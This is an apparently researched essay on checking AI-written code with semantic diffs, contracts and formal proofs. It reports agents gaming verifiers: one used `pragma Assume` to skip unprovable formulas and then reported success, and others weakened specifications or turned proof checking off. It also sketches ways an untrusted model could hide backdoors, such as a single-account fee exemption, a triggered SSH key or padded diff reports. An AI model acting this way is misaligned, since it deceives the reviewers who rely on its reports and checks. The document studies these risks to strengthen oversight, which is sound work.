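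A language model writes the contract and can easily describe what `shrink` should do instead of what it does. If the model adds "out.height = box.height - 2", ESBMC rejects the contract because the old code doesn't change the height. If the model omits the height from the list of things that `shrink` may modify, ESBMC finds the line that writes it, and the tool includes that line in its next request to the model. The model gets up to five rounds of corrections, though most contracts that succeed do so in the first. A contract could also pass trivially by requiring something impossible of its inputs, so the tool checks for this and reports such passes as inconclusive.

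The result covers only the callers that somebody checks. The tool finds callers by parsing the source text and misses calls made through function pointers or macros. It detects side effects only when a function writes through one of its pointer arguments, so a new `shrink` that also changed a global variable could pass.

Without contracts, Charalambous and colleagues reached a verdict on only 70 of the 272 pairs in EqBench-C, with no false proofs. According to the benchmark's labels, 14 of the 70 verdicts were false alarms, but some of those labels were wrong.

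Charalambous and colleagues then tried contracts on the undecided pairs. With contracts from Opus 4.8, the tool reported differences in 35 more pairs, of which 9 were real and 26 were false alarms. Contracts from two other models did about as well. None of the three models added a correct proof of equivalence, so on these programs, contracts gave the reviewer more reported differences to check and did not reduce the amount of code left to review. One contract, from the small model Qwen3.6-27B, led the tool to pass a pair that the benchmark labels different. They do not count this as an error, because the two programs behave the same on every input for which the old one finishes.

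Charalambous and colleagues tested whether a contract that covers only what a caller needs is much weaker than a fuller one. They had models write contracts for 51 small C programs and then try to strengthen the accepted ones for up to five rounds. Where a solver could compare the first contract with the last, the two were equally strong in 18 of 20 cases for Opus 4.8, 13 of 15 for Kimi K2.6 and 14 of 18 for Qwen. Stopping at the first accepted contract therefore loses little compared with what the same model could have achieved. These results are weaker evidence that the contracts are complete, since a model may leave the same behavior out of both the first and the last.

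### Subtracting the intended change

A reviewer can use a semantic diff by writing down the intended change, removing it from the report and examining everything that remains. In the payment system, where refunds are negative amounts, suppose a developer asks for a fee of 0 on refunds. The reviewer writes: "If the amount is negative, the new fee is 0. Otherwise, nothing changes." The semantic diff of the model's version then has two rows:

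| Inputs | Old fee | New fee |
|---|---|---|
| amount < 0 | amount / 100 | 0 |
| account = 7305918264410937526 and amount ≥ 100 | amount / 100 | 0 |

The first row is the requested change. Nobody asked for the second.

If the intended change is this simple, the reviewer can have a solver do the subtraction by adding the change to the old program:

```
expected(account, amount):
    if amount < 0:
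        return 0
    return reference(account, amount)
```

The reviewer then checks the model's version for full equivalence with `expected`. This is stricter than conditional equivalence, which would accept code that charges any amount on refunds.

The subtraction has to compare the new results as well as the inputs. If the developer instead asks to raise the fee from 1 to 2 percent, the fee changes on every payment of at least 50 cents. A reviewer who dismisses all differences on those payments also dismisses the differences for the exempt account. A row should count as intended only if the new fee is the requested one, amount / 50.

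If a difference remains that the request does not explain, the reviewer should ask the model to remove it or ask the developer to approve it explicitly, even if the model has explained it. Some genuine improvements will have to wait for a separate request, which seems acceptable.

Several tools try to recognize intended differences automatically. *Testora* (2025) compares the behavior of a change with the title, description and discussion of the pull request, the page on which a developer proposes the change. It classifies a difference as intended or unintended, and for an unintended one it adds an explanation and a test that shows the difference. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) summarizes the pull request in four fields and uses one of them, the expected change in behavior, to decide what must stay the same. In an example from *Harden and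 Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), the change's six-word title is enough to discard a test that requires the old behavior.

These tools have a weakness when the author is untrusted, because the model that wrote the code often writes the pull request too. If it describes its change as "remove fees for refunds and internal accounts", the exemption looks intended. The person who requested the change should write the statement of intent, and the model should not be able to edit it.

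### Vague requests and long reports

Subtraction doesn't work if the request is vague. "Make the fees fairer for special customers" could justify the exempt account and almost anything else in the report. The reviewer should ask the developer for a few concrete examples before reading the semantic diff, because after seeing the differences, the reviewer may be tempted to interpret the request to fit them.

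A long report is a problem even when the request is clear, because rows that nobody reads are no more useful than an undecided result. A change to a shared rounding function can alter the result of every procedure that uses it, and a rewrite with many new branches can add a row for nearly every path. An untrusted author could also add dozens of harmless differences, such as reworded error messages, so that the reviewer gives up before reaching the one that matters.

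Having the model split the change into two parts usually works better. The first part reorganizes the code without changing what it does, and a checker proves the result equivalent to the old version. The second part makes the requested change to the reorganized code, so its semantic diff should be short. If that diff is long, the model has probably done more than the developer asked.

Another way to keep the report short is to show reviewers only a few differences. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that generates tests when an engineer submits a change and looks for tests that the old version passes and the new one fails. The engineer sees specific examples and needs only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. Such tests can catch serious accidental bugs, but they don't reveal all the differences, so the absence of a failing test is weak evidence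 that the change contains no planted trigger.

### What user studies have measured

Two small controlled studies have tested whether information about behavior helps people review changes. Neither gave reviewers differences computed by a solver.

*Semantics-Assisted Code Review* (Menarini, Yan and Griswold, 2017) tested a tool called Getty. Getty runs a project's tests on the old and new versions, records properties that held in every run, such as "this value is never null", and shows which properties changed. Nine pairs of programmers reviewed three real changes to GSON, a Java library. Six pairs used Getty and three used GitHub's textual diffs. All three changes had passed their original reviews despite having hidden bugs or too few tests.

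All six Getty pairs noticed that tests were missing from the first two changes and suggested good ones. Only one of the three GitHub pairs correctly identified the missing tests in the first change, and another reported that the "functionality looks good". The Getty pairs tended to use the changed properties to guess what the code now did, then read the code to check their guesses. The GitHub pairs read much more code, got tired and sometimes gave up. A pair of novices using Getty struggled with the third change because they could not understand some of the properties.

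The comparison group had only three pairs, so these results are suggestive at best. Getty also infers properties only from test runs, so a trigger that no test reaches would not change the properties it shows.

Hanam and colleagues timed 11 participants, eight of them graduate students, as they searched three JavaScript changes for planted bugs or for calls to modified functions. Participants used a plain textual diff, a version that also marked all code that depends on the changed lines, and a version that sorted the affected code by the kind of change, such as a new value or a changed condition. Marking all dependent code brought no significant benefit. Sorting it helped with three of the four tasks:

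| Task | Reduction in average search time, compared with the plain diff |
|---|---|
| Find a variable that hides another of the same name | 46 to 75 percent |
| Find a call with wrong arguments | 76 to 84 percent |
| Find all calls to modified functions | 29 to 59 percent |
| Find a wrong condition | No clear change |

The last row is the most relevant to hidden behavior, because a condition usually triggers such behavior. Some participants said the tool made wrong conditions harder to find because it hid the surrounding code. Participants also knew what kind of bug to look for, unlike a reviewer of untrusted code.

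Newer studies look at the structure of changes. In *CG-Diff* (2026), seven people with review experience each reviewed one pull request on GitHub and another in a tool that arranges changes by which functions call each other. *Rasoi* (2026) gave visual diffs to experienced users of coding agents. One wanted to see which parts of a system still depended on Firebase, an outside service that the system was moving away from. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which reviewers search AI-written code for hidden behavior with and without a solver's semantic diff, so it is unknown how often a reviewer would notice the exempt account in a report with fifty rows.

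## Checking new code that has no earlier version

A semantic diff needs two versions of a program, but new code has only one. The reviewer can instead state properties the program must have and run a checker that tries to prove that each one holds for every input or find a counterexample. The checker will miss hidden behavior that breaks none of these properties, so choosing them matters as much as choosing the reference program does when comparing two versions.

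### From memory safety to a full specification

Some properties, such as memory safety, make sense for almost any program. A memory-safe program never reads or writes outside the memory that belongs to it, and a reviewer can demand this without knowing what the program is for. A full functional specification, by contrast, defines the right result for every input in scope. Many properties lie between these two. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) lists four possible properties for a queue shared by several threads, including memory safety and first-in-first-out order, and a proof of one does not establish the others.

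Suppose the fee function is new, and the request is to charge one percent, rounded down, on payments of zero or more. Different properties exclude different kinds of hidden behavior:

| Hidden behavior | A property that rules it out |
|---|---|
| A very long customer name overwrites neighboring memory | The function never writes outside its memory |
| Some payments earn the customer money | The fee is never negative |
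| One account pays nothing | The fee is amount / 100 for every account |
| Every account number goes to an outside server | The function returns a fee and does nothing else |
| The running time reveals the account number | None of the above; timing needs its own property |

A proof of memory safety rules out only the first row. It would also rule out accidental leaks like the one in `filetop`, which copied kernel memory from beyond the end of a file name. But a program that deliberately sends account numbers to a stranger can still be memory-safe, because it uses its own memory and ordinary network functions.

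Bad code can satisfy a weak property. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean and prove at least one fact about each. A separate review of this first attempt found that fewer than half of the functions it checked held up. The proofs were correct, but many of the facts they proved were nearly useless. For example, one function counts the numbers in a range. The statement "if it returns an answer, the answer is at least 0" is also true of a version that always crashes and of one that returns 0 whenever the numbers are very large. The statement "it always returns the right count" rules out both. A second agent now checks whether a broken version of each function could also satisfy what was proved. For untrusted code, this check should consider a version that makes an exception for a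 single account.

A reviewer who mainly fears leaks can state secrecy as a comparison of the program with itself. Let s₁ and s₂ be any two values of a secret, such as a password, and let x be everything else the program reads. The property is

seen(x, s₁) = seen(x, s₂)

where seen(x, s) includes every message, file and result that an outsider can observe, and the running time if the reviewer wants to cover it. Security researchers call this property noninterference. It is an equivalence check in which the candidate serves as its own reference, so it needs no older version, and it excludes leaks even if the program scrambles the secret first.

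Many useful programs violate it. A login page has to reveal whether a password was right, and a payment system has to send account numbers to a bank. The reviewer must allow these exceptions, and an untrusted author can try to send extra data through them.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project to prove a narrow property that is easy to state for many programs. In this collaboration with Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

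All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. They already had small test programs that accept a string of bytes and pass it to the library. A fuzzer runs such a test on a great many strings and watches for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the project automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, which Claude then had to prove. For each test, the theorem has roughly this form:

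for every byte string b shorter than 64 MB, test(b) exits normally

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project proved that 239 tests exit normally, meaning that they finish without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 byte strings within the size limit, so a fuzzer could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

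The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open design for processor instructions, so a compiler bug cannot make the program that runs differ from the one that was verified. That is a risk with tools that check source code or LLVM IR. The proofs also do not require rewriting the library in a language designed for verification. But they do not cover the same library compiled for another kind of processor, because the instructions are different.

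The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET gives 600,000 lines as typical for a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. No person could read this much, so the result depends on Rocq checking the proofs.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If a bug can cause a crash that the theorem rules out, the theorem can be proved only for the repaired library and guarantees nothing about the old version.

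The theorems assume a simplified model of RISC-V and Linux, and OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code when a program runs) and faulty hardware as risks that the proofs do not address. An untrusted author could put a trigger in a second thread, in a file larger than 64 MB or in a function that no test calls.

Even inside those limits, the fee function with the exempt account would pass, because returning 0 is not a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly argues that logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. When Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, the simplest ones worked best.

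A reviewer could make the same kind of theorem much stronger by adding an assertion, which is a line that stops the program if a condition is false:

```
test(bytes):
    account, amount = decode(bytes)
    assert fee(account, amount) == amount / 100
```

If `decode` can produce every account and every valid amount, the theorem "this test never fails" now means that the fee is always right. The exempt account would make the theorem false. But somebody has to know the right answer to write the assertion, which wasn't necessary for writing the original tests.

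Sometimes a published standard defines what the code should do. In the same project, Claude helped prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, which defines the zlib data format. Stating more ambitious properties can also expose more bugs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a company blog post about verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain, reports bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 missed.

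### A new interpreter for Python

The Anthropic and Theorem project also produced a new interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust. OpenNET reports that the interpreter came with a proof, made with the Rust verification tool Verus, that it matches the semantics of CPython.

Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has no precise written definition, and in practice the language is whatever CPython does. A proof therefore needs a formal semantics that someone has written to describe CPython's behavior, and that description could be wrong. To test the match, the project ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs in both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences in the remaining programs, about 850, were known edge cases. If the interpreter provably follows the description, these runs also test the description.

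Random programs are good at exposing common mistakes, but a bug that affects one such program in ten million has about an 84 percent chance of going undetected in all 1.7 million runs. The proof also covers rare programs, if the description of CPython is correct for them.

The result for random testing is plausible. If a bug affects one random program in ten million, a test of 1.7 million random programs will miss it about 84 percent of the time. Missing all five bugs would be alarming if they were ordinary mistakes, but expected if somebody had deliberately made them rare. The reported figures alone don't show who planted the bugs or whether they were meant to be hard to find.

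A hostile author who could read the specification would look for behavior it does not constrain and put the fault there. Tests that plant faults without targeting those gaps cannot measure how often such an author would succeed.

Planting faults in a program can make a failed proof look more informative than it usually is. If the original program passed, a failure after the change points to the planted fault. A new program from a model has no earlier pass to compare with, so a failure may only mean that the prover missed a valid proof.

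A more convincing test would give one team the specification and reward it for every harmful change that still passes the proof. It would also include programs written in good faith, to measure how many fail the proof.

### Security software that passed every proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote and verified themselves, including encryption routines, a secure messaging client, and prototypes of SSH and other network protocols. The agents used SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification. Its verifier, GNATprove, turns contracts and possible run-time errors into logical formulas and passes them to SMT solvers. GNATprove proved all 49,280 formulas, about a tenth of which came from a hash map that people had written.

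Philipp puts the agents' work through four layers of automatic checks, from strongest to weakest:

| Check | What it covers | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every input, for the properties in the specification | Anything the specification omits |
| Known-answer tests, which use published inputs with their correct outputs | The exact result on those inputs | Faults on other inputs |
| Interoperability tests with independent programs, such as OpenSSH | The protocol as a whole, in real exchanges | Faults that those exchanges do not trigger |
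| Timing tests | Leaks through running time in the code that the tests exercise | Timing leaks elsewhere |

Most of the proofs covered narrow properties. For the post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and for the protocols as a whole, GNATprove mainly proved the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array. It could prove that the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key exchange compute the right results, because their mathematics was simple enough to model.

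One of the post-quantum schemes, FrodoKEM, comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. Every proof still succeeded, because the code never overflowed or accessed memory outside its arrays. The code also matched the published test values for the smallest size, and only the test values for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

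The agent also made a mistake in SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers. SSH derives each encryption key by joining several values and hashing them. The first line below is the standard, and the second is what the agent wrote:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

K is a secret that both computers share, H is a hash of their opening exchange, and X is a letter that indicates which key to derive. The opening exchange appeared to work because it doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and decrypted each other's packets, so testing the program against itself might not have revealed the mistake.

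Both faults were accidents that affected ordinary use. An untrusted author could write code that follows the standard in every normal connection and uses a predictable key only when the other computer sends a particular name. The proof of no run-time errors would still succeed, and the exchange with OpenSSH would work unless the test used that name. Checking the code against a functional specification of the key derivation would expose the trigger. The central equation of that specification is the first line above.

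Proofs can now also cover the security of an entire protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that verified the machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messenger. People guided one agent as it wrote the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs, which the system accepted only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specification. One proved property is the secrecy of the handshake in which two users agree on a key. A backdoor in the code covered by this theorem would contradict it if the backdoor revealed the key to an eavesdropper. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description.

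The SPARK agents also tried to get around the checks. When one could not prove some formulas about ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, it used the command `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof. It then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade this use of the command. The agent later marked many pieces of code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes them from proof.

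A script could reject every use of that setting, but some code legitimately needs it, including the code that opens network connections. Philipp therefore relies on written instructions and human review. This exception makes leaks harder to prevent, because code that sends data over the network is an obvious place to put one. GNATprove checks that the rest of the program calls such code according to its contract, but does not examine the code itself.

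The agents needed fairly little help. A supervisor chose among their proposals and gave general advice, but wrote no code or proofs. Where the SMT solvers could not settle a formula, an agent wrote a proof in Isabelle. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. FrodoKEM took roughly six of those hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than writing the software by hand, but says this single comparison is only illustrative.

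### A processor interpreter built without supervision

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) removed the supervisor too. They supplied the requirements for a program that interprets the 47 instructions of RISC-V's basic 32-bit set, and no human intervened after that. Agents using Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the properties, code and proofs within 30 minutes. They produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, from which a tool generated 2,848 lines of C++.

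The instruction JALR shows how the agents specified what the program should do. JALR jumps to a new address and saves the address of the instruction that would otherwise have run next. Suppose a JALR instruction is at address 100, the register it names contains 2001, and its offset is 4. The interpreter adds 2001 and 4, sets the lowest binary digit of the sum to 0, and jumps to 2004. It saves 104, since each instruction takes up four bytes. The agents wrote three properties for JALR: the saved address is correct, the new address is correct, and the new address is always even.

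A fourth property requires everything else to stay the same, including memory and all the other registers. Without it, an instruction could jump to the right place and also copy a secret from a register into memory. Verification researchers call this a frame condition. It excludes many kinds of hidden behavior without requiring the reviewer to guess what an untrusted author might add.

Fang and Xiong gave agents the same task and the same 30 minutes with the verification language Dafny, but the agents did not finish. When a proof fails, Rocq shows exactly what remains to be proved, whereas Dafny's solver often ran out of time. This difference plausibly explains the failure, but a single failed run is weak evidence that Rocq is better for agents in general.

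The weakest point for oversight is that the agents wrote the properties as well as the code. Rocq confirms that the code matches the properties, but it can't confirm that the properties match the RISC-V manual. The interpreter passed 265 tests, but a language model wrote those too. AFL++ fuzzed the interpreter for 12 hours on 98.2 million inputs and found no crashes or hangs, but this is little evidence that its results are correct.

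A reviewer who distrusts the agents could read the properties or compare the interpreter with an established RISC-V simulator. The simulator can serve as a reference because both programs implement the same public standard. The comparison suits an SMT solver because each instruction does a small, fixed amount of work. Reference programs also exist for much other "new" code, including the SSH prototype, so a reviewer should look for one before settling for a list of properties.

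The design helps prevent data leaks. Fang and Xiong put as much of the program as possible into Rocq functions, which can only compute a result from their inputs and cannot open a file or send a message. They left input and output to a small layer of ordinary C++. If the translation from Rocq to C++ is faithful, which they assume, the verified part can leak data only through the results it returns. The C++ layer has no proof, so a person needs to read it.

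Fuzzing can help with such unproved parts. *who watches the watchers* describes an experiment on lean-zip, a compression library in Lean with a proof that decompression reverses compression. A Claude agent ran it 105 million times with the fuzzer AFL++ and several memory checkers, and found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code. The agent did find a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, and a flaw in the unverified archive parser that an attacker could use to disable the program.

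## Applying the check to large codebases

Most of the programs in the experiments so far have fewer than a few thousand lines, while a company's code may have millions. The computation needed for a check usually grows faster than the program, so buying more computers doesn't solve the problem for long.

### Why checks grow expensive

The number of paths doubles with each independent branch, so 30 branches give 2^30 paths, about 1.07 billion. At a millisecond each, checking them all would take more than twelve days. A single solver query can cover all the paths without listing them, but in the worst case it takes about as long.

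Concurrency also increases the number of cases to check. Two threads that take 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion orders. Checkers can skip many orders that lead to the same result, but *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) points out that the number left typically still grows exponentially with the number of threads. Many tools avoid the problem by leaving concurrency out, as do the proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

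Loops need invariants, and in a large program many functions may have to preserve the same one. The checker also has no code for outside services such as a bank's server, so somebody has to describe how the server can reply. If the description allows replies that the bank never sends, the checker raises false alarms. If it omits a reply that the bank does send, an untrusted author can use that reply to trigger harmful behavior that the checker misses.

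Real code also contains features that research tools often don't support, such as macros, inline assembly and calls into other languages. Donaldson recalls that the developers of Coverity, a commercial bug finder, had trouble just parsing the many dialects of C that their customers used.

Even a small edit, such as renaming a variable or reordering two assertions, can make an SMT solver time out on a proof it used to finish. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have reported this problem in production code. In one verified access-control system, the problem grew with the codebase until it delayed releases. Donaldson expects AI agents to be good at repairing these broken proofs. He is less sure that they can change the basic limits of automatic checking, since even a capable language model can't reduce the number of states a program has.

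### Three components, checked one at a time

The main remedy is decomposition. The reviewer, or an agent, describes what each component requires and guarantees, proves that the component's code fits this description, and then uses only the description when checking the rest of the program. Suppose a billing program has three components:

```
bill(line):
    account, amount = parse(line)
    f = fee(account, amount)
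    return receipt(account, f)
```

| Component | Requires | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| `parse` | `line` is a valid payment record | `account` and `amount` are the values in the record, and `amount` ≥ 0 |
| `fee` | `amount` ≥ 0 | The result is `amount` / 100 |
| `receipt` | `f` ≥ 0 | The text states `account` and `f` |

The goal is to prove that for every valid record, the receipt shows a fee of one percent. The proof has four steps:

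1. Prove that `parse` meets its description, looking only at the code of `parse`.
2. Prove the same for `fee`, assuming that the amount is not negative.
3. Prove the same for `receipt`, assuming that the fee is not negative.
4. Link the results. `parse` guarantees the amount that `fee` requires, and an amount of zero or more divided by 100 is a fee that `receipt` accepts. The three guarantees together then give the goal.

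If each component has ten independent branches, the whole program has over a billion paths. Checking the components separately reduces that to 3,072 paths (3 × 1,024). The reviewer can also reuse the results. If a model later rewrites `fee`, the reviewer has to repeat only step 2, as long as the description stays the same. But a change that lets `parse` return negative amounts for refunds would affect the other components too.

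An exemption for one account makes step 2 fail. If an agent has weakened the description of `fee` to "the result is between 0 and `amount`", the exemption passes step 2, but step 4 fails because the weaker description doesn't imply a fee of one percent. A reviewer who has fixed the final theorem therefore doesn't need to trust the descriptions in between.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) relies on the same principle in a far larger proof. It uses AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Each kernel function has separate files for its specification, its machine instructions, its proof, and the link between that proof and the proofs of the functions it calls. Early in the project, a single file held all of this, and agents would change a function's specification to make the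 proof easier. Separate files made clear what an agent was allowed to edit and let several agents work at once.

Linking can expose bugs that no component's own proof reveals. In xv6, kernel messages and user program output go to the same device. Each path's proof succeeded alone but required exclusive control of the device, so the two proofs could not be combined. This reflected a real bug in the code, because both paths could detect free space in the device's buffer and then overfill it together.

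In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work on xv6, agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but not at inventing the concepts that would make the specification short. When they specified the file system, they described every operation in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications became so long that the agents could not finish the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to make them describe the operations in terms of files, directories and a directory tree instead.

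### One generator for 1,276 specifications

*lf-lean*, which Theorem published in February 2026, uses a task-level specification generator. This program writes the correctness theorem for any instance of a certain task, such as translating a program from one language to another. People review the generator once instead of writing a specification for each program.

The task in *lf-lean* was to translate *Logical Foundations*, a textbook about programs and proofs, from Rocq to Lean. The textbook contains 1,276 formal statements. Each one went through five steps:

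1. The generator took the Rocq statement and wrote a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent wrote a translation in Lean.
3. An existing tool converted the translation back into Rocq, because the theorem compares two pieces of Rocq.
4. The agent tried to prove the theorem.
5. A grader checked that the proof was valid, that it proved the required theorem, and that it added no unsupported assumptions. If the check failed, the agent revised its translation or proof.

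For a translation to count as correct, the generator requires functions that convert values in both directions without losing anything. It doesn't require strict equality because Rocq treats identical data types in different files as different types. For logical statements, conversion functions aren't enough, because any two true statements can be converted into each other. The statement "true" would then count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", if the compiler is correct. The generator therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond.

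AI agents translated 1,237 statements, or 97 percent, without help. Of the other 39, six were very difficult and blocked the rest. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33.

Decomposition made this possible because the agents received finished, proved translations of the earlier statements and had to add only the new one. More than 90 percent of the statements depend on at least one earlier statement, and some depend on as many as 61. When a model had to translate a statement together with all its dependencies, each additional dependency cut the number of successes to roughly a third, and no attempt succeeded with more than nine dependencies. Theorem estimates that attempts without decomposition would have solved less than 20 percent of the textbook.

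The textbook's statements take up about 6,000 lines of Rocq. The Lean translation is about 25,000 lines, and the proofs that it is correct are about 215,000 lines, or 36 for each line of the source. The models wrote about 7 million lines of proof in total, including failed attempts and duplicates.

### How far human effort stays constant

Theorem argues that with such a generator, the amount of human oversight needed stays constant however much code the models translate. This is true of defining correctness, because one generator covered all 1,276 statements. But human work on the hard cases grows in proportion to the code if the same share of statements needs help. In a collection 100 times as large, people would have to solve 600 statements, which would take about 1,500 hours, still very little time per statement in the collection.

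The share could also be higher in ordinary software. *Logical Foundations* is a textbook written in a language made for proof, and its statements average fewer than five lines and don't read files, use the network or run in several threads. Even there, longer statements were much harder. Judged by how much computation the models needed, 93 percent of the shortest statements were easy, but only half of those with 14 to 16 new lines and none with 20 or more. Many functions in commercial software are longer than that. A generator for C also has to handle memory layouts and undefined operations, which R2C2 does for about three dollars per short program.

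The best-known number from *lf-lean* is a 350-fold speed-up, which compares 15 hours of human work with an estimated 2.5 person-years to write the proofs by hand. Theorem based the second figure on earlier verification projects, in which the median output was 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, 6,000 lines of source code would take about 2.3 person-years. The published explanation applies the rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 person-years, so the 2.5 figure makes sense only if the rate applies to source lines. The earlier projects include operating system kernels and compilers, and an expert might well work through textbook exercises faster. The 15 hours also exclude the time spent building the generator, the grader and the software that ran the agents. The time saved was probably large, but 350 is a rough estimate that favors the AI side.

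The translations also have a weakness that matters for maintenance. In the forum discussion *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*, Gross (2026) gives the "very big" caveat that the strict test pushes models to copy the structure of the original, which makes the Lean less natural than what a person would write. Optimizations are supposed to change the structure, so applying the same approach to them would need a looser definition of correctness and probably harder proofs.

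A generator prevents the model from controlling the theorem, but a gap in the generator would let the same kind of hidden behavior through in every program it covers. The generator therefore deserves more careful review than any single specification.

### Whole repositories and a kernel

Decomposition is harder when the agent has to work out which facts the components share. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 43 multi-file Lean projects with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The agents received the specifications and had to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any agent, even when the agents received working code and had to write only the proofs.

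The failures tended to involve properties that several files must preserve together. The agents usually worked on one specification at a time instead of first proving general lemmas that many proofs could use. They sometimes chose a simpler algorithm to make a proof easier. This worked well on the easier projects, but on the harder ones it often broke proofs or builds elsewhere in the project.

The xv6 proof shows that agents can get much further with expert guidance. It covers a kernel with interrupts, several processor cores and a file system that survives power failures. The agents wrote most of it in 102 days, but the two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words. Most prompts were short requests to finish a particular proof, and the researchers used the long ones to settle how to describe some part of the system.

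Agents have also sped up smaller proofs. Paraskevopoulou (2026) directed Claude Code to prove one step of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, and no human wrote any of the proof code. The proof took 94.5 hours, whereas human experts had needed several months for a closely related step. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the agent could use the experts' proof as a template.

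| Project | What the proof covers | Lines of proof | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by people | Operating system kernel, 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 | About a person-year to update the proofs after one new feature |
| CertiRocq step, by an agent | One step of a compiler | About 6,000 | 94.5 hours (Paraskevopoulou) |
| *lf-lean*, by agents | Translation of about 6,000 lines of textbook statements | About 215,000 | 15 hours of human work on six statements |
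| xv6, by agents | Operating system kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and several user programs | About 1.6 million | 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions |

The costs in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the projects. The subscription price for xv6 leaves out rented computers and the researchers' time. About a fifth of the xv6 lines are tool output, such as a copy of the kernel's machine code in Rocq. The proof is also long because it works at the level of single processor instructions. By comparison, CompCert, a C compiler that people verified by hand, has a little over five lines of proof for each line of compiler code.

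*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) measures how much work is saved by translation validation, which checks each of a compiler's outputs, compared with proving the compiler correct. A coding agent wrote three compiler optimizations both ways. Proving an optimization correct for all programs took the agent 8 to 20 times as long as writing one whose outputs a separate checker tests. The ratio falls to about four if the work on improving that checker is included.

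When a model has to make one mechanical change in thousands of files, such as replacing an old function with a new one, the reviewer can ask it for a script that makes the change instead of thousands of separate edits. The reviewer can then check the script's outputs or prove the script itself correct. Checking the outputs usually takes less work at first, and a proof is worth the effort only if people will use the script often.

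### When the code changes but the proof doesn't

Developers also have to update proofs when the code changes. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that this would doom program verification, because verifying a modified program might be as hard as verifying the original. Updating seL4's proofs for one new feature took a person-year, which suggests that their concern had some merit.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how easily refactoring breaks proofs. They used rules, not a model, to turn 185 short Lean programs into 458 refactored versions. Lean proved that each version gives the same results as the original. The researchers then tried each original program's correctness proof, unchanged, on the new versions.

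Moving some of the code into a helper function usually broke the proof, while giving the whole result a temporary name never did. After code was moved into a helper, 4.3 percent of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with between 13 and 27 percent of the proofs from three specialized AI models. In one example, a function returns the last digit of a number. The human-written proof starts by replacing the function's name with its code. After the refactoring, that code is just a call to the helper, so the next step has nothing to simplify.

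Adding the helper's name in one place fixed 109 of the 139 broken proofs where Mandiga and Li could try it, including 51 of the 54 human-written ones. A broken proof is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the new code. The comparison between people and models is less informative because it is based on 21 to 25 very simple programs. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and each could prove only about one program in seven to begin with.

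For a change that should preserve behavior, an equivalence check can make the old proof useful without any repair. If

new(x) = old(x) for every x, and old(x) meets the specification for every x,

then new(x) meets the specification too. Mandiga and Li kept their equivalence proofs separate on purpose, since they wanted to test the old proofs alone, but a maintainer has no reason to. The project does have to keep the old version and its proof. After many such changes, it may be simpler to have an agent write a new proof for the current code.

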